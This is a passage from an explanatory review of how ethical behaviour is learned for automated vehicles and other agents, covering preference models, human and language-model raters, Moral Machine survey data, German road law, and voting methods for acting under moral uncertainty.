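The method for estimating $P_H$ makes this worse. At the paper's confidence setting of 0.95, each additional record of one action over another multiplies that action's estimated odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If 60 of 100 recorded drivers speed past a school and 40 slow down, the estimated odds against a person slowing down are $19^{20}$ to 1. The method therefore treats the split as if every driver sped, and the agent would lose points for slowing down. A lower confidence setting would soften the effect.

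### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A preference model handles the same split far more gently. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives every outcome a score $R$ and sets the probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit people's answers as closely as possible. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, the best gap between the scores is

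$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A 90–10 split gives a score gap of 2.2, and a 99–1 split gives 4.6. When raters are unanimous, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. This is a problem when there are few raters. Two people judging the same pair can only split 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, so the best-fitting gap is either zero or infinite. In practice, the model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every pair, which keeps the scores finite but may fit them to chance patterns in the data.

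The formula also assumes that the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B by 60–40 and B beats C by 60–40, the gap between A and C must be 0.81, so about 69 per cent of people should prefer A to C, a prediction researchers can check.

A larger difficulty for ethics is that the gap measures how much people agree, not how much is at stake. The cargo drone's weights were 1,000 for a death, 20 for losing the drone and 2 for entering closed airspace. Suppose 99 per cent of raters say that a death is worse than losing the drone, 99 per cent that losing the drone is worse than entering closed airspace, and 99 per cent that entering closed airspace is worse than nothing happening. Bradley–Terry would space the three harms evenly, at 13.8, 9.2 and 4.6. With those as weights, the 2 per cent chance of killing two people scores 0.02 × 2 × 13.8, or about 0.6, and the 90 per cent chance of losing the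 drone scores 8.3, so the drone would risk killing the two people to save itself.

Designers can avoid this by asking people to compare risks instead of certain outcomes, for example a 2 per cent chance of two deaths against a 90 per cent chance of a lost drone. They can use the answers to estimate how much worse people consider a death than a lost drone. But people have to judge small probabilities, and designers have to ask many more questions.

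Human preferences are already commonly used to train self-driving cars outside ethics. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses them for driving style, and *VL-DPO* (2026) checks its planned paths against human ratings from 0 to 10. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a model to judge pairs of paths as people do, after discarding pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Discarding them is sensible for a general measure of driving quality, but in an ethics module the close calls are often the cases that matter, and an even split in human judgments is useful information.

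Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, asked 89 Dutch university students to make 24 ethical choices each. Every choice offered two actions by an automated car and a status quo option. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, legality, the victim's responsibility for the danger and how much of a full life the victim had already had. The researchers used the answers to estimate a weight for each attribute with a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices held back from fitting, compared with about a third for random guessing among three options.

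The result is a short list of weights that a regulator could read, so nobody has to trust a neural network. Gros and colleagues have not yet used the weights to train a vehicle. They also kept severe and minor injuries in separate questions, so no student had to weigh a minor injury against a death. An agent trained on these weights, however, would make that comparison whenever it drove.

### Two hundred crashes and two raters

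*The Ethical Decision Head*, published in August 2026 by a team at Stony Brook University, does connect a preference model to a driving policy. The module takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and then chooses whether to maintain course, swerve left or swerve right. Each decision is a single step, so unlike the car that waited behind the cyclist, the agent can't plan ahead.

The team wrote 200 crash scenarios and a codebook of rules for answering them. The agent receives each scenario as 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The codebook's "utilitarian" answer is the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. That action was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, maintain course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The team used 160 scenarios for training and kept 40 for testing.

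Separately, two people from a university population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. A Bradley–Terry model learned from their answers, and the agent trained on the sum

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ covers basic safety and $R_{\text{learned}}$ is the preference model's score. The weights suggest that human judgment dominates. But the software rescales the learned scores and cuts them off at −3 and 3, so they can move the total by at most 4.2 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how large the numbers in the base reward are.

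After two million training steps, the agent matched the utilitarian answer in 17 of 40 tests (42.5 per cent). When the team removed the human feedback and trained directly on the environment reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

Another condition, called "Kantian", always counted maintaining course as the right answer. The agent learned this reliably, but a program that ignored its input could also be right every time, and the team presents the condition only as a control to show that the training software works. It captures little of Kant's ethics. The codebook forbids swerving into an empty lane, but an optional penalty in the same system, meant to stop the car from using pedestrians as a means, applies only to swerves that hit someone.

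The two headline percentages are measured differently. The 90.3 per cent is the highest point on a training curve, and a peak overstates an agent's performance compared with a final test. It can't be a score on the 40 test cases, because 36 correct answers make 90.0 per cent and 37 make 92.5, and it can't be a share of 160 or 200 either. The fairer comparison is with the other agent's training curve, which levelled off near 50 per cent. The gap is still about 40 points, so training with the feedback did make the agent much worse at minimising casualties.

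Reaching 90 per cent without feedback is not a great achievement, though, because the agent's input already contains the number of pedestrians in each direction. A one-line program that picked the direction with the fewest would get nearly everything right.

The 42.5 per cent score is also lower than the 50 per cent that an agent would get over the full set by always swerving left. With only 40 tests, 17 correct answers are compatible with a true rate from about 29 to 58 per cent, a range that includes the rate expected from picking one of the three actions at random.

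### Did the raters teach self-sacrifice?

The team argues that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent faithfully learned this from them. It links the result to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The evidence for this explanation is poor, but if it is correct, the finding is important because the same thing could happen wherever developers train vehicles on human feedback.

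The agent can swerve left, swerve right or go straight, and none of these actions is defined as self-sacrifice. A swerve might kill the passengers, but the codebook scores only pedestrian casualties, and counts of the three actions don't show whether a swerve was meant to protect passengers or pedestrians. The agent never swerved left, which was the correct action in exactly half the scenarios. That alone, without any moral motive, accounts for the team's report that the agent departed from casualty minimisation in favour of self-sacrifice in about half of them.

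Omission bias doesn't fit the pattern either, because it should make an agent as reluctant to swerve right as to swerve left, and this agent did swerve right. If the 40 tests had the same mix of answers as the full set, 20 of them called for a left swerve, which the agent could not get right, and it got 17 of the other 20 right. An agent that had learned to do nothing would have got only 12 right. Omission bias also differs from self-sacrifice, and the two conflict whenever the car has to swerve to sacrifice itself.

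The team also reports that the preference model overfitted. Its scores levelled off while the true measure of casualties kept getting worse, which the team attributes to "human preference noise". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent learned the raters' values faithfully. A model that has fitted noise from two people may ignore one action for many reasons. Perhaps the pairs included few left swerves, or the raters thought of the left as the side with oncoming traffic, which would be a reasonable objection to swerving there, unrelated to heroism.

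The team accepts that two raters would be too few even if the model had fitted them perfectly. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that psychologists found in 1994 that omission bias is stronger in some people than in others. Two raters could easily both have a strong bias by chance.

Before any training, researchers can count how often the raters preferred a trajectory that harmed the passengers. They can also ask about such choices directly. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), for example, investigates both cars that sacrifice their driver and cars that sacrifice a pedestrian.

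### Error, or evidence against the theory?

Even if the raters did favour self-sacrifice, it isn't clear that anything went wrong. The team asks whether human supervision is the right way to make an agent follow a particular theory. It probably isn't, because a manufacturer that wants a car to minimise casualties can write that into the reward. If the manufacturer wants the car to do what people judge best, the codebook is the wrong standard. The test should then be whether the agent agrees with human choices it has not seen before, which the 42.5 per cent figure doesn't measure.

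Some departures from a theory do look like mistakes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adviser who would let a scheduled surgery go ahead but would not arrange the same surgery for the same patient, at the same risk, if it weren't already scheduled. Its test puts each question in two forms, so that doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. For a car, the two questions would be whether a car heading straight should swerve and whether a car already swerving should straighten up, with the same people in the same places. Someone who answers "leave it alone" both times has chosen different victims. *The Ethical Decision Head* includes no such pairs, so it can't separate a preference for inaction from an opinion about who should be hit.

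People have little to test a moral theory against except their considered judgments. If a theory requires a car to steer at a bystander, and people still object after thinking it over, their objection is some evidence against the theory. The paired test doesn't settle the matter, because it counts two refusals to act as bias. A person who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it could refuse both times on principle.

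The disagreement is about whether the difference between causing and allowing harm matters morally, and whether it matters for a car. It seems to matter less for a car than for a startled driver, because the software computes a steering command either way, and the people who wrote or trained it had months to think. But by turning, the car still endangers a bystander in the next lane who was safe until then.

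A designer can accept some human feedback and reject the rest. A judgment deserves more weight if many raters share it and still hold it after a fuller explanation of the consequences, while one that changes with the wording of the question is a poor basis for a reward. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study of moral judgment in traffic simulations, describes a "hybrid" approach, favoured by some scholars, that combines lay intuitions with expert judgment. The Stony Brook team suggests calibrating raters or giving them a more structured procedure. This could remove careless answers, but if the designer keeps calibrating until the raters agree with the codebook, their judgments add nothing to it.

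### Language models as judges

People are slow and expensive raters, so some researchers ask a language model instead. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, start with an agent that has already learned to drive. Software describes each situation in words, and the model GPT-4o-mini scores the possible actions from five moral standpoints: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. A formula merges the scores into one number for each action, $f(a)$, and the agent trains further on the reward

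$$r = f(a) - \lambda\,D(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

The last term uses the same distance measure as ethics shaping, but here it penalises the agent for straying from its original driving. The weight $\lambda$ therefore limits how far the moral scores can change the car's driving, and a designer still has to choose $\lambda$.

The journal version, *AMULED* (2026), reports that in Wu and Lin's rescue task, the agent trained on the language model's feedback rescued 38.4 per cent more people than one trained on "human" feedback. The "human" feedback again came from a program following ethical rules. Both agents had more collisions than the original agent. A hand-written reward of 400 points per rescue and 20 for staying in lane produced the most rescues, but with excessive collisions and lane changes. The language model's feedback balanced rescues against collisions and lane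 changes better than that particular reward did.

The judge also made mistakes that would be serious in traffic. In a companion task, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk without waking sleeping babies. GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose to move right because that led towards the milk, even though its own output stated that a baby was there and that waking it would be wrong. Moving up would also have led towards the milk. A larger model, GPT-4o, handled a similar prompt better. The robot also woke more babies when the prompt asked for a "moral" agent without naming any theory, 3.0 per run instead of 0.6.

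Language models also show omission bias. Lee and colleagues put their paired questions to eight models, and GPT-4o-mini chose inaction in both forms of the question in 45 per cent of 218 scenarios. They had selected scenarios on which moral theories disagree, which raises the rate. The eight models averaged about 30 per cent on these scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample of the wider pool. Asking the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes pushed them towards acting in both forms instead.

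This may have affected the driving experiment. Dubey and colleagues found that the judge they prompted as a consequentialist favoured inaction, so its agent stayed in lane more and rescued fewer people. That is odd for a theory that judges actions by their results, but staying in lane also avoids collisions, so its judgments may reflect a trade-off between collisions and missed rescues.

Other results suggest that a language model's moral judgments are an unreliable basis for a reward. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could change when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) compared 52 models with human judgments in driving dilemmas. The larger models' judgments were fairly close to people's, but new versions were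 not reliably closer than old ones. A manufacturer that retrained its module with the latest version of the same judge could therefore change the module's ethical decisions unintentionally. Dubey and colleagues did not check their agent's decisions against human judgments, and they recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes uses such as kitchen robots.

People can also correct a model's scores before another model is trained on them. In *KnowVal*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model score 160,000 pairs of a driving path and a rule from traffic law, defensive driving or ethics. People then reviewed the scores and fixed apparent errors. The value model trained on these scores rates 20 candidate paths on the 16 most relevant rules, from −1 for a violation to 1 for compliance, and the car takes the path with the best weighted average. These ratings are used to choose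 the path, not as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Each rule gets 0.7 times the weight of the one before it, so the most relevant rule counts for about 30 per cent of the total. A path that broke that rule as badly as possible but kept the other fifteen would score 0.40. A path that kept the most relevant rule perfectly but scored only 0.1 on each of the others would score 0.37. If the most relevant rule is to yield to a pedestrian, the second path should score higher.

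*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward and instead has a language model drive in simulation. The model draws on 135 worked cases based on ten Confucian principles, such as benevolence and propriety. An author with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy reviewed every case, so the values come from one expert, whereas the Stony Brook team used two untrained raters. The system completed 93, 86 and 72 per cent of its runs in three increasingly difficult kinds of traffic, 8 to 25 percentage points more than the best competing system.

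A successful run there meant 30 steps without a collision, which measures safety rather than benevolence. Xia and colleagues ran into the same problem with standard driving benchmarks. In one of their examples, a car that slows down at a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians gets the same collision rate and driving score as a car that soaks them.

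## Training when people and moral theories disagree

A reward learned from human judgments depends on who made them. The Stony Brook team used two raters, and Gros and colleagues used 89 students. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes by far the largest collection of judgments about automated cars. The Moral Machine website, launched in 2016, gathered about 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

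Each dilemma showed a car that could not avoid killing one of two groups of up to five characters, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They less strongly favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course.

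Averages from this experiment are easy to misread. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. Since one group lives and the other dies, people spared the young about three times in four. The figure would be almost the same whether everyone moderately favoured the young, or half the respondents always spared the young and the other half thought age irrelevant. The site had no option for saying that age should not matter, so that second group would still spare the young half the time.

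Awad and colleagues also compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a strong preference for women and a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Differences within the population were smaller. Among the about 490,000 people who gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, none of these traits reversed any preference.

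### The car people want others to buy

People also give conflicting answers depending on whether they are judging how cars should behave in general or choosing one to buy. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that protected its passengers at all costs. Participants also disapproved of a law requiring cars that would sacrifice their passengers, and said they would be less willing to buy such a car. The evidence comes from six online surveys, which MIT News dates to between June and November 2015, before most people had ridden in an automated car.

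Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could therefore increase deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year, a million automated cars that protect their passengers cause 20, and a million that minimise casualties cause 19. If 60 per cent of drivers would buy the protective car, a million cars on the road cause 52 deaths. If the law requires the casualty-minimising car and only 50 per cent buy it, they cause 59.5. Deaths rise because the law prevents only one death per million automated cars, while more people keep driving themselves.

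The finding means that a learned reward depends partly on how the question is worded. A manufacturer that asks customers which car they would ride in will train a different module from a regulator that asks citizens how all cars should behave.

### Holding an election in advance

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed a way to turn such data into decisions in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), using answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. It works in three steps:

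1. For each person, software fits a set of weights to their answers, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children who die.
2. It averages the weights over everybody, which gives a single model of the society's preferences.
3. When the car faces a dilemma, it scores each option with the averaged weights and takes the highest.

The group proved that, given the averaged model, the option with the highest score is also one that many standard voting rules would choose, so the vehicle can pick that option without holding a vote on the road.

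Averaging the weights can give a different result from a majority vote, however. In models of this kind, someone who answers consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers. Using the Bradley–Terry formula for simplicity, suppose two people each choose option A over B 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 in A's favour, and a third chooses B 95 per cent of the time, a gap of 3 in B's favour. The average favours B, although two of the three people lean towards A. Perhaps firm convictions should count for more, but the model will also give larger weights to a person who always spares the young without reading further than to one who considers the circumstances.

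Each person's weights are also rough, because Moral Machine visitors made only about 17 decisions on average and the game had 20 kinds of character. Many of these errors cancel out across more than a million people, but a prejudice that most of them share does not.

### Should a survey decide?

Awad and colleagues are cautious about using their results this way. Their participants chose to take part and don't represent their countries' populations. The dilemmas also treated it as certain who would die, but no car could be certain of this. Awad and colleagues say public opinion need not be the final authority, but policymakers should know it because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant.

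Another objection is that the survey asks about the wrong situations. NC State (2023) presented a study by Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević that aims to replace trolley-like dilemmas with realistic traffic situations. Dubljević says in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as driving slightly over the speed limit. His group's later study, described by NC State (2025), uses short stories about such decisions to collect judgments that could train automated cars. These judgments would be better data for the cyclist case than 40 million answers about brake failure, which don't address how much room to leave a cyclist.

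A majority may lack the right to decide whom the car should hit, and better survey questions would not answer that objection. Most respondents would rather the car hit a homeless person than an executive. Even if a module learns that preference perfectly, the homeless person can reasonably object to being treated that way.

### A patent application and a prohibition

Rathore and Griffith (2026) nevertheless propose using the survey to control vehicles. Texas State University filed their US patent application, *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles* (number 20260125079), in November 2025, and it was published the following May. Its broadest claim covers obtaining human judgments collected "via a moral machine framework", training a reinforcement learning agent on them to determine the preferred ethical action, and carrying out that action to control the vehicle.

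One of the narrower claims uses a Bradley–Terry model to measure how strongly people prefer each action. Others convert those strengths into "credence values", which represent confidence in a moral theory, and use them in the reward or to guide a vote. In another, a language model simulates moral reasoning "by considering demographic distinctions in human preferences". A patent application describes what its inventors want to protect, so it isn't evidence that the system works or that anyone plans to install it.

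A car that had learned all the Moral Machine's preferences would be illegal in Germany. The country's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules in 2017. As Awad and colleagues summarise them, rule 7 puts human life above animal life, in line with the survey. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the survey's three strongest preferences. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a car may be programmed to sacrifice a few people to save many.

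The legal counterpart is section 1e of Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament extended to driverless vehicles in 2021. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give either life more weight because of personal characteristics. The 2026 text of the act keeps this wording.

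The prohibition also affects more careful surveys. Gros and colleagues' list of weights includes one for how much of a full life the victim has already had, which is close to age. A designer can delete that weight from a short list, but removing the influence of age from a neural network is harder, because the network may infer a pedestrian's age from height or walking speed even if it never receives the age itself.

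Even without any survey, a car with an accurate model of injuries would tend to steer away from an 80-year-old rather than a 30-year-old, because the older person is more likely to die in the same collision. The act does not specify whether that counts as weighting lives by a personal characteristic or as reducing harm. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula leaves out age, so the question does not arise.

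### Why rewards from two theories do not add up

Even a person deciding alone would face disagreement between moral theories. For the cargo aircraft without power, going for the field had a lower expected number of deaths, but trying for the runway had a lower maximum risk to any individual. Someone who finds both standards plausible is morally uncertain, with confidence divided among several theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents to act under this uncertainty. They call the confidence in each theory its credence, and the credences add up to 1.

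The obvious method is to give each theory its own reward, multiply it by the theory's credence and add the results. Ecoffet and Lehman use a simulated trolley problem to show what goes wrong with this method. A trolley is heading for $X$ people, and the agent can flip a switch to send it towards one person instead. The utilitarian reward here is based on everyone harmed, while the deontological reward is based only on harm that the agent causes.

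| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, rescaled | −10 | 0 |

Suppose five people are on the track and the agent has a credence of 40 per cent in utilitarianism and 60 per cent in deontology. With the ordinary deontological reward, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2, so the agent flips the switch. With the rescaled reward, switching scores −6.4, so the agent does nothing. Yet both versions of deontology rank the options in the same order. Neither theory determines how many utilitarian points a deontological point is worth, so the agent's decision depends on the scale the designer picks.

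### Two ways for theories to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman instead treat the theories as voters whose influence should depend on their credence alone. They tested two voting methods.

In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole trial. At each step, a separate learning agent for each theory spends some of its budget for or against the available actions. The software multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and chooses the action with the highest total. Each agent learns to get as much as it can for its own theory, so it votes tactically.

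Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly. The vote of theory $i$ for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the credence, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the theory expects after that action, and $\mu_i(s)$ is its average over the available actions. The spread $\sigma_i$ measures how far the theory's values typically lie from that average, over all the situations the agent meets. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so the choice of scale cancels out.

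Ordinary Q-learning estimates $Q_i$ by assuming that the agent will next take the action theory $i$ rates best, but another theory may win the next vote. In one test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push a large man in front of the trolley. With Q-learning, utilitarianism often won the vote to lie and then lost the vote to push, so the agent lied for nothing. A car with this fault might pull halfway out to overtake and then move back. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed the problem by learning $Q_i$ from the action that the combined policy actually takes next.

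### When the minority wins

The two methods can give opposite answers when a theory has less than half the credence but a lot at stake. One example uses the same 40–60 split, with ten people on the track, and treats the dilemma as a single choice between two actions. In the experiments, $X$ varied evenly between 1 and 10, which gives utilitarianism a spread of about 2.6 and deontology a spread of 0.5.

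For utilitarianism, switching is worth −1 and doing nothing −10, so switching is 4.5 above the average. For deontology, switching is 0.5 below the average. The total vote for switching is

$$0.4 \times \frac{4.5}{2.6} \;-\; 0.6 \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} \;\approx\; 0.69 - 0.60 = 0.09$$

and the agent flips the switch. With five people on the track, the utilitarian vote falls to about 0.31 and the agent does nothing. The changeover comes at nine people.

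Under Nash voting, both theories cast all their votes on this one decision, because unused votes are worthless afterwards. Deontology wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and would still win with a thousand people on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same pattern in training, where the theory with the higher credence always won. When each trial contained two trolley problems in a row, Nash voting became partly sensitive to the stakes, because a theory could save votes for a more important decision later. A car makes many decisions per trip, so insensitivity to the stakes may matter less on the road than in a single dilemma.

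A deontologist might not consider it a fault for a method to ignore how many people are at risk. They could argue that if steering a trolley at a bystander is wrong, it is wrong however many people are on the other track, and that letting the number of people override this prohibition already favors utilitarianism.

The methods also differ in whether they allow a compromise. In another test, the agent could push the large man, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. The table shows the total votes under variance voting when six people are on the main track and the credences are equal. It again treats the problem as a single choice.

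| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Total vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.25 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.41 |
| Do nothing | −6 | 0 | −0.17 |

Diverting the trolley ranks first under neither theory but is acceptable under both, so it wins as a compromise. Nash voting, by contrast, almost never chose it in the experiments, because even a slight majority of credence in one theory was enough to select either pushing or doing nothing.

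### The option nobody wants

Variance voting also has a fault, which is that adding an action the agent never chooses can change its decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people, with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the decision from switching to doing nothing. The added action widens the spread of utilitarian values far more than that of deontological values, which weakens the utilitarian votes on every other action. By the same calculation as before, with ten people on the track, the agent flips the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37 per cent without the doomsday action and about 78 per cent with it.

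Nash voting did not have this problem, but Arrow's theorem implies that some such defect is unavoidable. If a voting method without chance always respects unanimous preferences and is never affected by irrelevant options, it must let a single voter decide everything. Variance voting respects unanimity, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does not.

This could cause trouble in a car, where planning software generates many possible paths, some of them terrible. If the car used variance voting, adding a path through a crowded bus stop could change which of two sensible paths it took. Deleting options that are unacceptable under every theory helps in the simple case. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the terrible option would stay in if it ranked well under a third theory, even one with a small credence.

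The experiments illustrate these properties well, but they are small, using grid worlds with two theories and one training run per variant. Nash voting in particular was often unstable. Where training did not settle, Ecoffet and Lehman chose by eye the result that seemed most representative.

### What the designer still has to choose

With voting, designers don't have to choose a scale, but they still have to choose the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman used two, and Dubey and colleagues had a language model score actions from five moral standpoints. Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues added justice in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, defining it partly as not harming people who are crossing legally. They set its values by hand, such as −1 for harming someone who is crossing legally and −0.5 for a lie. Under another definition of justice, the car might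 protect whoever is most vulnerable, including a child who runs into the road.

Small choices within a theory can matter a great deal. Pradhan and colleagues set the deontological value of doomsday at −100 instead of −10. Using that number in the previous example lowers the required credence in utilitarianism from 78 per cent to 25, even though the deontological values of the ordinary options are unchanged and nobody would ever choose doomsday.

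The spread also depends on which situations the agent meets in the simulator. If $X$ varied between 1 and 100 instead of 1 and 10, and there were no doomsday option, the agent would need a credence of about 86 per cent in utilitarianism to save the same ten people. Adding some very large accidents to the training set would therefore make the car less likely to act in smaller ones.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the designer could supply the credences or survey the people affected. Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, took them from the Moral Machine, as Rathore and Griffith's patent application describes. They treated the preference for saving the larger group as credence in utilitarianism and calculated it separately for each pair of group sizes. With these credences and Nash voting, the agent always diverted the trolley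 to save the larger group when one person was on the other track. When two people were on the other track, it did so consistently only if more than three were on the main track.

Thapa and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent's decisions match people's. In a single decision under Nash voting, however, a fully trained agent follows whichever theory has the majority, so matching most respondents' choices is weak evidence. Under variance voting, the agent did not always match those choices. With two people on one track and one on the other, it let the two be hit, although utilitarianism still had the higher credence. By the earlier calculation, utilitarianism needs a credence of about 84 per cent to prevail when so little is at stake.

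Converting people's choices into credence in a moral theory is doubtful in any case. Someone may save five people over one because the five were crossing legally, without believing in utilitarianism. And if the credence in utilitarianism rises with the size of the group, the method counts group size twice, once in the utilitarian reward and once in the credence.

Instead of voting, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) use hypothetical retrospection in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. This procedure checks whether a decision would still be defensible in hindsight after each of its possible outcomes. They tested it on the problem of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. A designer still has to supply the moral theories used to judge the outcomes.

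None of these methods determines who should make the choices. The software would work equally well whether a manufacturer set the credences privately, a regulator published them, or an elected body voted on them. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents on many credences, so people can change them later without retraining the policy. A regulator could use this to correct a mistake quickly, but a manufacturer could also use it to make its cars favour their passengers.

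## Updating the rules after deployment

People can alter an ethics module in service by changing the credences, changing the reward, or giving new feedback on how the vehicle behaves. The module can also keep learning from experience under the same reward.

A vehicle that learns from experience updates its estimate of each action's value in response to the traffic it meets, without anyone deciding to make a change. Whoever controls the software, usually the manufacturer or a regulator, changes the reward by editing a weight or a limit on risk. Feedback comes from passengers, other road users or paid raters, and depends heavily on whom the manufacturer decides to ask.

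New experience can have the same effect as a change in ethics, although it looks the least like one. In the earlier cyclist example, the oncoming traffic cleared in three steps, so waiting was worth 7.3 points and squeezing past was worth 6. Suppose the car moves to a busier city, where a gap takes five steps to appear. Waiting is now worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so the best policy is to squeeze past, even though the penalty for a close pass is still 4 and nobody has decided that cyclists deserve less room.

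### Following a change in the reward

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) argue in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* that machines need to keep learning because moral views change over time. They designed two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, to follow a reward that changes while the agent is running.

Both keep the table of values from ordinary Q-learning. A table needs a limited number of rows and columns, so the algorithms use self-organizing maps, which are grids of points that gradually spread out over the data. Each new reading then counts as the point nearest to it. In the experiments, one map had 144 points for situations and another had nine for actions, which gives a table of 1,296 values. At each step, the agent does the following:

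1. It finds the point on the situation map closest to its current readings.
2. It looks up the values of the nine actions there and picks one at random, with better actions more likely.
3. It adds a little random noise to the action's settings and carries it out.
4. If the result beats the value in the table, it moves the action's point towards the noisy version.
5. It updates the table, including the values for similar situations and actions, and moves the situation map towards what it observed.

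QDSOM uses a "dynamic" kind of map, whose points barely move when one of them already lies close to the new reading.

Designers normally reduce the randomness of an agent's actions and its learning rate during training so that the policy stabilizes. Chaput and colleagues keep both constant. An agent with a learning rate near zero would hardly respond to a new reward, and an agent that had stopped trying other actions might never discover that a different action had become the right one.

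They tested the algorithms on a simulated neighbourhood energy grid, in which homes, offices and a school decide how much electricity to use, store, buy or sell. At first the reward only discouraged over-consumption. After 2,000 steps, it became the average of that aim and equity, which means keeping the buildings equally comfortable. A harder version added each building's own comfort to the average after 6,000 steps. The table gives the mean scores over ten runs in the largest setting, with 100 buildings and a full year of consumption data. DDPG and MADDPG are two standard actor-critic algorithms.

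| Reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-consumption only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| One change | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Two changes | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM and DDPG scored about the same when the reward stayed fixed, but QSOM scored clearly higher when the reward changed. QSOM also had the highest score on both changing rewards in the three other settings. QDSOM, which uses dynamic maps designed for sudden changes, scored below QSOM throughout.

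The scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show how long an agent behaved badly after each change. The first change was also mild, because an agent could do well under the new reward with its old behaviour. If no building used any electricity, there would be no over-consumption and everyone would be equally uncomfortable. Only adding comfort created a real conflict, and neither change reversed an earlier value. The researchers also wrote each new reward and chose when it took effect. QSOM can't detect a moral change itself and can follow one only after someone has expressed it as a formula.

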